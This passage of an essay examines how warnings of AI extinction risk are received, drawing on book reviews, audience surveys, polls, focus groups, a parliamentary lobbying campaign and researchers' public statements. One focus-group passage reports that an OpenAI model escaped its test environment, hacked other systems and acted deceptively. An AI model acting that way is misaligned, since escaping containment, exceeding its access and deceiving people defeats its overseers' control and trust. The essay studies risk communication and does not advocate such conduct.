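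The review in Reason, a libertarian magazine, rejected both the remedy and the danger, which looks like solution aversion, but the reviewer also gave arguments against the danger that don't depend on disliking regulation. The other reviewers mostly judged the danger separately from the remedy. Ball hated the remedy more than any of them but allowed that the scenario might come true. The reviewer for The Argument doubted that the world would agree to a ban, but thought it outrageous that companies were trying to build superintelligence, and compared their efforts to Microsoft running a nuclear weapons programme. Steven Levy of Wired found the proposals even less likely than extinction, but admitted that he couldn't be sure Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong.

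Collier thinks the remedy and the argument for it have to be judged together. A limit of eight GPUs makes sense if one AI might suddenly improve itself so much that the amount of computing power hardly matters, but far less sense if several competing systems improve over years. A reader who balks at the limit has a reason to re-examine the premises, but disliking the remedy doesn't show that the danger can't exist.

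Transformer's reviewer accepted that the measures followed from what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but objected that the pair had described them "in the most shocking way possible". The reviewer argued that they could have proposed a treaty without dwelling on bombs, because all international agreements depend implicitly on military force. Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite conclusion in 2023, when he defended the op-ed by arguing that since all law rests on force, an honest writer should say so.

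The same reviewer calls the writing smug and the sentences tortured, and says that the book's flourishes "do not project competence", which is a problem when the remedies are "so draconian". Readers plausibly expect more careful writing from someone who asks for airstrikes than from someone who asks governments for very little. Reviewers disagreed about the writing, though. Ball thought the book's parables had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety", while the Guardian's reviewer, David Shariatmadari, found the book clear.

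### Discounting the confidence and keeping the warning

Several reviewers thought readers could discount the book's certainty and still take its warnings seriously. Bayesian Investor (2025), a blogger who called the book "implausibly certain of doom", still thought its warnings should worry people. He recommended reading it with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule in mind that an eminent old scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, but very probably wrong when he says something is impossible. A reader who applied this rule would believe that a superintelligence could kill everyone but doubt that every plan to prevent it must fail.

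Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, gave similar advice: "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Collier reports that the prominent bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers even though they were much less certain of its main premise. She thought this was a mistake, because small differences in how a takeover might happen lead to quite different policies.

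In the Guardian, Shariatmadari cited a failed forecast Yudkowsky made about nanotechnology, but argued that an overconfident serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed forecast is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but not to dismiss the danger. A speaker would be wildly overconfident if only one in ten of the predictions he made with 99% confidence came true, but a one-in-ten chance of extinction would still be alarming.

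Few reviewers dismissed Yudkowsky as not worth hearing. The New York Times came closest when it likened the book to Scientology, according to Marcus. Ball began his review by saying that people who scream about the sky falling can usually be ignored, but that Yudkowsky "is not most people". He pointed out that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Sam Altman credits him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This suggests that Yudkowsky is influential, but not that he is right. Ball also mentioned Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and two of its admirers, one a central figure in a cryptocurrency collapse and the other the leader of an alleged cult.

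Yudkowsky's standing is weaker among specialists. Collier describes his institute as increasingly isolated within AI safety, the field he founded, where most researchers disagree with it on important points. A newspaper reader may therefore know him as the field's founder while many people in the field see him as its most extreme member, and both are accurate.

The book reached a large audience despite its certainty and drastic demand. It made the New York Times bestseller list within three weeks. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, its admirers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. But people may buy a book with a frightening title without believing it, and reviewers are paid to look for faults that other readers might miss.

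### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a thirteen-minute talk at Harvard about the book. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

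The attendees estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment by choosing one of seven bands. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which overstates the change. The average rose only from 50.5% to about 57%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

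| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The speaker predicted extinction and wanted a worldwide halt, but this did not repel the newcomers. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little, none lowered their estimates. Their confidence in those estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. An hour with a very confident speaker made people surer of their answers to a question on which AI researchers disagree widely. They may have learned something, or the speaker's confidence may have influenced them.

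The ten self-described experts are too few to support much of a conclusion. Two moved down and none moved up, but if each of those two had been equally likely to move either way, there was a one-in-four chance that both would move down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could give more weight to the counterarguments, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier designs would have. Alternatively, the experts may already have heard all of Soares's arguments.

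The results give little idea of how a typical audience would react. People had chosen to come, and the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their answers. There was no control group, so the change could reflect politeness towards the speaker or the effect of answering the same question twice. Forty people completed only the first survey. If they were less impressed than those who completed both, the matched sample overstates the effect.

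Soares was also a co-author of the study, so a supporter of the argument was measuring its success. The study did not measure what the audience thought of him. Listeners could have raised their estimates while deciding he was a fanatic, or left them unchanged while finding him sensible.

### Warnings of extinction and worry about present harms

When the extinction statement came out in 2023, critics worried that it would distract people from harm AI was already doing. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's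 benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. In every case, people worried more about these harms than about extinction.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these experiments do not show how extinction warnings affect institutions, and that the warnings could still draw funding or regulators' attention away from other subjects.

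### The least persuasive theme

Extinction warnings do badly when people compare them directly with other warnings about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

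Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The theme of a message mattered more than its style.

The test could only rank its eighteen messages against each other. People who found a message about jobs more compelling may also have found the one about extinction convincing, and the Zurich experiments suggest that many people take both seriously. The test also did not vary how certain a message sounded or ask people to rate a speaker. So it shows that extinction is a hard subject to campaign on, but not that confident warnings about it make the speaker look fringe.

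Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They think the first explains why people may notice a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

Their own results count against that explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they did better than messages about extinction. The theme of children did well too, even though people in focus groups associated it with the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, which are among the most painful reminders of death. The third explanation fits better, because few people can picture a superintelligence the way they can picture a grieving family or a lost job.

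There is some reason for caution about these findings. The researchers argue that campaigners should build support by talking about everyday harms, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. The researchers also say that the extinction statement and the 2023 pause letter hardly changed how often people searched online for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

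### Arguments that hardly move anyone

AI Impacts, which ran the survey of AI researchers, tried a more direct test in 2024. It asked Americans for the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each of them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. About 500 people took part in the main poll. Before they saw an argument, their mean estimate was 24% and their median was 11%.

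About 65% of respondents gave the same answer again, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by 1.3 percentage points. That would be about 100 people raising their answer and 75 lowering it, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in fifteen. In an earlier and much smaller round, which printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their answer and seven raised it.

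One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Although this has nothing to do with extinction, people rated it the third most compelling argument. They may have been judging whether it was true rather than whether it was a reason to fear AI, but the result still calls for caution about any study that asks people how convincing they find a message. Fewer people raised their estimated probability of extinction after reading the decoy than after reading most of the real arguments, so those estimates are a better measure than the ratings.

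The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. This is surprising, since campaigners use it constantly. The likely reason is that the text suggested experts put the risk at around 5%. Someone who had just said 24% could sensibly lower their estimate after reading that. The 2023 statement gave no figure, so it could not have had this effect.

In AI Impacts' polls, people changed their estimates more when they heard that ordinary human processes might get out of control, through misuse, dangerous tools or speed, than when they heard about AI systems with bad goals. AI Impacts calls the polls casual, and with about 45 people per argument, ranking the eleven arguments is mostly guesswork. People also gave noticeably lower estimates when they chose from ranges that included "less than 1%" than when they typed a number.

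### Company heads and a real incident

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. The July script argued for taking catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

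By the August sessions, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident was known. Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The danger, which earlier groups had dismissed as speculation, now seemed real to both conservatives and liberals.

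Engagious also made other changes in the August script, acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. It also tested the two scripts on different groups in different weeks. So the incident probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much, or whether the conservatives distrusted the executives' motives or simply wanted an example.

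Appeals to authority did poorly elsewhere as well. Trippenbach and colleagues found that appeals to consensus worked less well than descriptions of tangible risks, and expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts poll. Famous names apparently did earn the 2023 statement a serious hearing from politicians and journalists, but people can give a warning a hearing without believing it. When eminent people have signed a warning, a prime minister can raise the subject without fear of looking foolish. A voter in a focus group has no such worry and wants to know what AI has actually done.

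The reactions to policy are more relevant to drastic proposals. In July, people supported all six measures in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. In August, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation", which fits solution aversion. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. A worldwide agreement is a far bigger step than a domestic reporting rule, but for these men it addressed the worry about China that domestic rules raised.

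### A direct test of certainty and proposals

None of these studies varied at random how certain a speaker sounded or how drastic her proposal was, and then measured her standing. The reviews can't fill the gap, because every reviewer read the same book. Yet the experiment would be fairly simple. Each participant would read one short article by an invented AI researcher, and the articles would differ in three ways:

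| What varies | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk of extinction | 10% | 95% |
| Proposal | Annual safety reports by AI companies | A worldwide ban on training larger models |
| Signatories | The researcher alone | The researcher and 300 others, including famous scientists |

Every combination would appear, making eight articles. Participants would rate the researcher's competence, integrity and goodwill, and say separately whether she is within the range of experts worth hearing. They would also guess how many AI researchers agree with her, estimate the danger themselves, and say whether they support the proposal. Each participant would read only one article and so would have no rival speaker to compare her with, unlike the participants who rated an arrested scientist beside a blameless one.

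The differences might well be small, as they were in the experiments on verbal caveats and compulsory flu shots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 390 people in each of the two groups they compare:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Half of all participants would read "95%" and half "10%", whatever else their article contained, so the eight articles don't require eight groups of that size. About 784 people in total would be enough to test the effect of the stated risk, and the same people could also be used to test the effects of the proposal and the signatories.

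Testing whether the effect of a drastic proposal depends on the speaker's confidence takes more participants than testing either one alone. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky thinks it sounds insane to say that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies for voluntary audits. If he is right, proposing a ban should damage a speaker's credibility less if she puts the risk at 95% than if she puts it at 10%, and at 95% it might even help her. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between those two effects would take about 3,100 participants, four times as many as detecting a single effect of that size. That is still less than a third of the number who took part in the Zurich experiments, and the 1,063 people who ranked messages about jobs and children would have been enough to test confidence or proposals separately.

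## The dispute over speaking bluntly or with reserve

People who believe AI could kill everyone disagree about how openly they should say so. Some think a warning works best when the speaker says plainly what she fears, because careful phrasing makes her look ashamed or evasive. Others think dire language and drastic demands discredit the whole subject. No experiment has settled the question, so both sides cite campaigns, failed bills and private conversations.

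### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares argued for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks people are very good at reading social cues, so if a speaker seems embarrassed to believe that AI could cause extinction, listeners learn that the belief is embarrassing. In his view, they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a sensible worry that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share.

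Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the main problem. He would call it courageous to tell someone that AI is their most likely cause of death. His example of cowardice is a person who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. He accepts that seeming arrogant or overconfident annoys people and can cause a backlash, and his model speech to a senator opens with "you don't have to agree with me".

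A speaker can therefore be courageous without expressing high confidence, for example by saying plainly that she puts the risk at 25%. But the advice about cues also concerns manner. If she acts as if her belief is obviously sensible, some listeners will take that for the arrogance Soares warns against. He also offers no test of his claim about shame. The nearest evidence is that people thought less of sports advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability. That favours a steady manner, though a speaker can be unsure without being embarrassed.

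### Endorsements and a dinner

Soares's main evidence is how people responded to the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also reached people such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry through distant personal connections, and most of that group endorsed it.

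Soares acknowledges some of the filtering. Celebrities mostly ignored his cold emails, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. He couldn't recall any failed approaches through acquaintances, but thought he had probably forgotten a few because his team's table of attempts "devolved into chaos".

Without that table, nobody can work out a success rate. The count of national security professionals is better but tiny. Even if the seven had been a random sample, strong praise from five of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%. There is also no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the same people would have praised a gentler book on the same danger just as warmly.

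He also describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The strongest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years.

The guests clearly misjudged the official, but the story doesn't show that blunt speech persuades anyone, because the official already believed in the danger. Officials who dine with AI safety campaigners are also more likely than most to be sympathetic. Soares also mentions members of Congress who praised the book privately but wouldn't endorse it in public, presumably because they thought open agreement would still do them some harm.

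### A mild bill for an extreme danger

Soares applies the same reasoning to laws. He describes SB 1047, a California bill, as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of whom were friends, to name the threat of extinction and ask for regulation with "teeth". The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

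One of the bill's drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thinks such politicians saw the bill as an attempt at regulatory capture in a normal industry. He says it would "practically be fishy" for supporters who really believed everyone was going to die to ask for annual reports.

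Soares has a point, because people often judge sincerity by whether someone's actions match their words. If a tenant shouts that the building is on fire and then proposes a yearly inspection, few people will leave. But a legislator who is sincerely worried may still make a mild proposal, because she thinks it's all she can get or because she regards reports as a first step. Soares also understates the strength of the bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down.

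Soares admits that SB 1047's failure fitted both his view and his friend's. In the discussion of his post, a critic argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it, certainly not the companies and investors that had lobbied against the weak version. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. So even by his account, the bill's failure doesn't support the idea that bluntness wins votes.

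### Contested claims presented as obvious

Several people who replied to Soares agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but disagreed about what they should say. One, who doesn't believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, suggested that speakers find a position they can defend without embarrassment and state it plainly. That position could simply be that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

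Another commenter found it "really annoying" when people treat a contentious claim as obvious. Listeners start to wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, misjudges how many people agree, or is an ideologue. They also lose the natural opening to say that the claim isn't obvious to them. The commenter suggests signaling which claims are easier to accept, since most people will believe that AI is a huge deal more readily than that it might want to take our stuff.

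Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He was thinking mainly of people who lean towards 90% but hedge because they fear looking overconfident to colleagues who say 25%. An outsider who hears the hedging may conclude that these people aren't worried, when they and their colleagues disagree only about how worried to be.

Another commenter noticed that in Soares's good examples the speaker states their own view ("I don't think humanity should be doing it"), while in his bad ones the speaker pushes the listener to agree ("we can all agree"). Speaking for oneself may leave people freer to think. It could also make the speaker somewhat less credible, given the finding that "I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain".

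### Why "even a tiny chance" can sound like a trick

Cautious speakers often say that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument has the same form as a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger demands $10 and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill eight billion people. If you give this one chance in a billion, refusing him means eight deaths on average, so paying $10 seems worthwhile. If you think one in a billion is too generous, he can threaten more people. He can do this whether or not he has any magic, so people sensibly learn to distrust arguments that depend entirely on the size of the threat.

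One commenter warned that people who talk about AI risk can set off this distrust. The commenter had often encountered readers of posts criticising effective altruism who believed the movement wants people to worry about AI because of a low probability of a terrible outcome. Many of these readers thought the argument was manipulative, though comment sections under hostile posts are a poor sample of the public. Soares agreed that the argument does damage, and said that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is small. Others replied that they knew of informed sceptics who put the danger at 1% or less.

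Playing down the probability therefore also weakens a warning. Someone who believes the risk is 30% but says "even if the chance is very small" gives up her best argument, that the danger is likely enough to worry about in the ordinary way, and relies on one that sounds like a trick. Taking a risk of 5% or 10% seriously requires no exotic reasoning, since people insure their houses against far less likely events.

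### ControlAI in the British Parliament

The largest practical trial of plain language about extinction is a campaign by ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings that García Martínez held with British parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, 126 with politicians and 14 with staff alone. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

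ControlAI contacts politicians, briefs them, and asks them to sign a statement, hoping they will then speak publicly and act in Parliament. When it first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they said nobody would sign anything "with the word extinction in it". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The first ten were the hardest to get, but after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign sped up.

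In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author put the total at 125 by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The writers compare the campaign with eight others in Britain and rank it among the fastest. They disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that ControlAI commented on their draft, so the post is only partly an outside assessment.

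If about 160 politicians each had one meeting, a 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatures. The remaining 47 or so of the 125 would have signed without a briefing or before it began, perhaps because they saw trusted colleagues on the list. The rate also excludes everyone who turned down a meeting, and those who accept are likely to be more open to the subject.

How fast the campaign grew compared with others depends on whether one counts all parliamentarians or only MPs. It gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, twice as many as Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But only about half of its 93 signatories at Westminster were MPs, so it gained roughly 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge persuaded 87 MPs in about twelve months to back its call for a referendum on the European Union. However, the People's Pledge had a popular cause and a sympathetic press, while most parliamentarians had hardly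 heard of superintelligence.

None of these comparisons tests the effect of bluntness, because ControlAI didn't try a hedged version on a similar group of politicians. Without the word "extinction", ControlAI might have persuaded 60% of them, or 30%. The campaign does show that the staffers' prediction was wrong.

The statement is also more reserved than the campaign behind it. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees. Signatories also praise specialised AI for science and medicine, warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful systems. The statement doesn't mention a prohibition, which García Martínez raised more directly as politicians came to understand the issue. Under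 Soares's theory, pairing such a modest request with the word "extinction" should have seemed fishy, but almost half of those who could be won over in a meeting signed.

García Martínez also recommends modesty. Everyone in Parliament is trying to influence somebody, she writes, so confidence there is "cheap and often suspect". She advises advocates to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do about the danger, she began raising practical steps earlier.

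### Amodei's case for restraint

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement in 2023 but dislikes much of what others have said about the danger. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks people to avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty and intervene "as surgically as possible". By doomerism he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, quasi-religious thinking about AI. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" became the most prominent, used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its risks.

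Amodei follows his own advice about uncertainty. He writes that nothing in the essay is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that AI may advance more slowly than he expects. He wants limited rules for now because regulation can destroy economic value and coerce people who may turn out to be right. But he says stronger evidence could justify much stronger rules.

Amodei's essay is still alarming. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in about 2027. He says a competent official would probably call this the most serious threat to national security in a century. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His reserve also reflects a technical disagreement. He thinks people who argue that training will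 inevitably make AI seek power are treating a vague conceptual story as proof, so he isn't understating a private estimate of 95%.

Amodei's critics thought he had caricatured them. In a conversation Shapira published as *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Harlan Stewart, who works at Soares's institute, complained of a "missing mood" and a straw man about inevitability. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is conditional, so "inevitable" is inaccurate, but Amodei rejects their near-certainty even with the conditions attached. Other critics shared Amodei's main concern but objected that someone can think an AI takeover very likely for ordinary, non-religious reasons.

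Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found much to like in Amodei's essay for readers who know the basics and will listen because Amodei wrote it. Others will be put off because he runs a company that would lose a great deal from a ban and much less from narrowly targeted rules.

His account of the backlash is plausible but hard to check. Competition with China and the commercial success of AI could also have turned politicians towards its opportunities, and polls in 2025 still found that most people favoured restrictions. Lobbying may matter more than rhetoric, because ministers who hear mainly from companies will be told mostly about AI's opportunities, however tactfully campaigners phrase their warnings. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

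### Two warnings from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct.

| | Coxon | Hubinger |
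|---|---|---|
| Position | Had just resigned | Still at Anthropic |
| Stated probability of extinction | None | More than 10% within ten years |
| Remedy | A coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving AI models | None, but he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
| Current models | Not the subject of his warning | Low risk |
| Main complaints | Vague, with no proof | False expertise, marketing, or a scandal if true |

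Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) says Coxon's "authoritative confidence" and Hubinger's quick agreement conveyed how serious the matter was. But she complains that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of wrongdoing and no legislation that people could support. Her complaint about legislation is only partly right, since The Rundown AI quotes Coxon on the possible ban.

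Critics found it harder to attack Coxon's motives. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

Hubinger's number drew more criticism. According to Axios, many people took his post for either a communications gaffe or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market launch. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected "PR and marketing". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public will take "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert estimate, though no established field has a record of predicting such an event. Adding "I could be badly wrong" might have answered that objection, but it would probably have made people believe the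 figure less.

Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the rhetoric "deranged". He was angriest that employees would say such things about their own product and keep building it. Soares made a similar complaint about SB 1047, but Newport's was about a mismatch between the warning and the speaker's job. Coxon had avoided that mismatch by resigning. Newport would evidently disagree with Soares, who would consider an engineer courageous if he said that every AI company should shut down but kept working because he expected to be more careful than the next person.

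Hubinger's remark that current models pose a low risk did little to soften the news. PinkNews reported it below a headline about all humans dying, and Axios quoted his 10% estimate without the remark. Axios explained that people outside the industry heard 10% as a safety alarm because nobody would board a plane with those odds. The estimate is also more unusual than a 2023 survey of AI researchers makes it look. Nearly half of them gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but the question set no deadline, whereas Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years.

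Politicians took both men seriously. Within about two days Ted Cruz, whose objections to regulation Soares had quoted, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments when he called for an international treaty, according to Gaydio. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) described extinction risk as "once a fringe obsession" that everyone was now talking about.

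Bluntness alone can't explain this response, because Geoffrey Hinton had given odds of 10% to 20% years earlier without a comparable one. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes. Lichtenberg adds that ideas can spread in an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

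Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, believes Coxon was sincere but thinks the episode did harm. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and worries more about cyberattacks and AI-assisted bioweapons. He expects people who want faster progress to dismiss every kind of safety work as the delusion of "doomers", which is the polarisation Amodei feared. He also describes a "religious energy" among staff at the leading labs, especially Amodei's own company, Anthropic. Amodei had made the same charge against the doomers.

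### Saying less than one believes

A researcher who privately puts the risk at 95% but tells a reporter that there is "some risk" will probably seem more reasonable than one who says 95%. She does so by misleading people about what she thinks. Although her words are literally true, listeners assume that people say roughly what they mean, so they will guess a number far below 95%.

Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, did say that concern tends to increase with seniority.

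When many people publicly understate their estimates, they make honest colleagues look fringe. Suppose that five of ten researchers privately put the risk at 5% and the other five put it at 60%, for an average of 32.5%. If the worried five all say 10% in public, the public average is 7.5%. If one of them then admits to 60%, she will look like a lone extremist, although half the group privately holds that estimate.

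An honest speaker can still be polite, begin with the claims her audience will find easiest to accept, and mention every doubt she really has. She may also have two honest estimates of the risk. Her own reasoning might lead her to 95%, while the disagreement of able colleagues might persuade her that 40% is more accurate. She can give either figure if she explains which it is, but she shouldn't defer to her colleagues only when a journalist is listening.

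The same standard rules out exaggeration. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone and announces that we are all going to die has also misreported her view, even if the claim wins attention. The standard applies to remedies too, so a campaigner who wants a permanent ban but asks for safety reports should say that the reports are a first step. García Martínez advises advocates never to change their message to please a political party, because politicians talk to each other and will notice. A researcher who would rather not estimate the risk can decline, which is more honest than giving a low number she doesn't believe.
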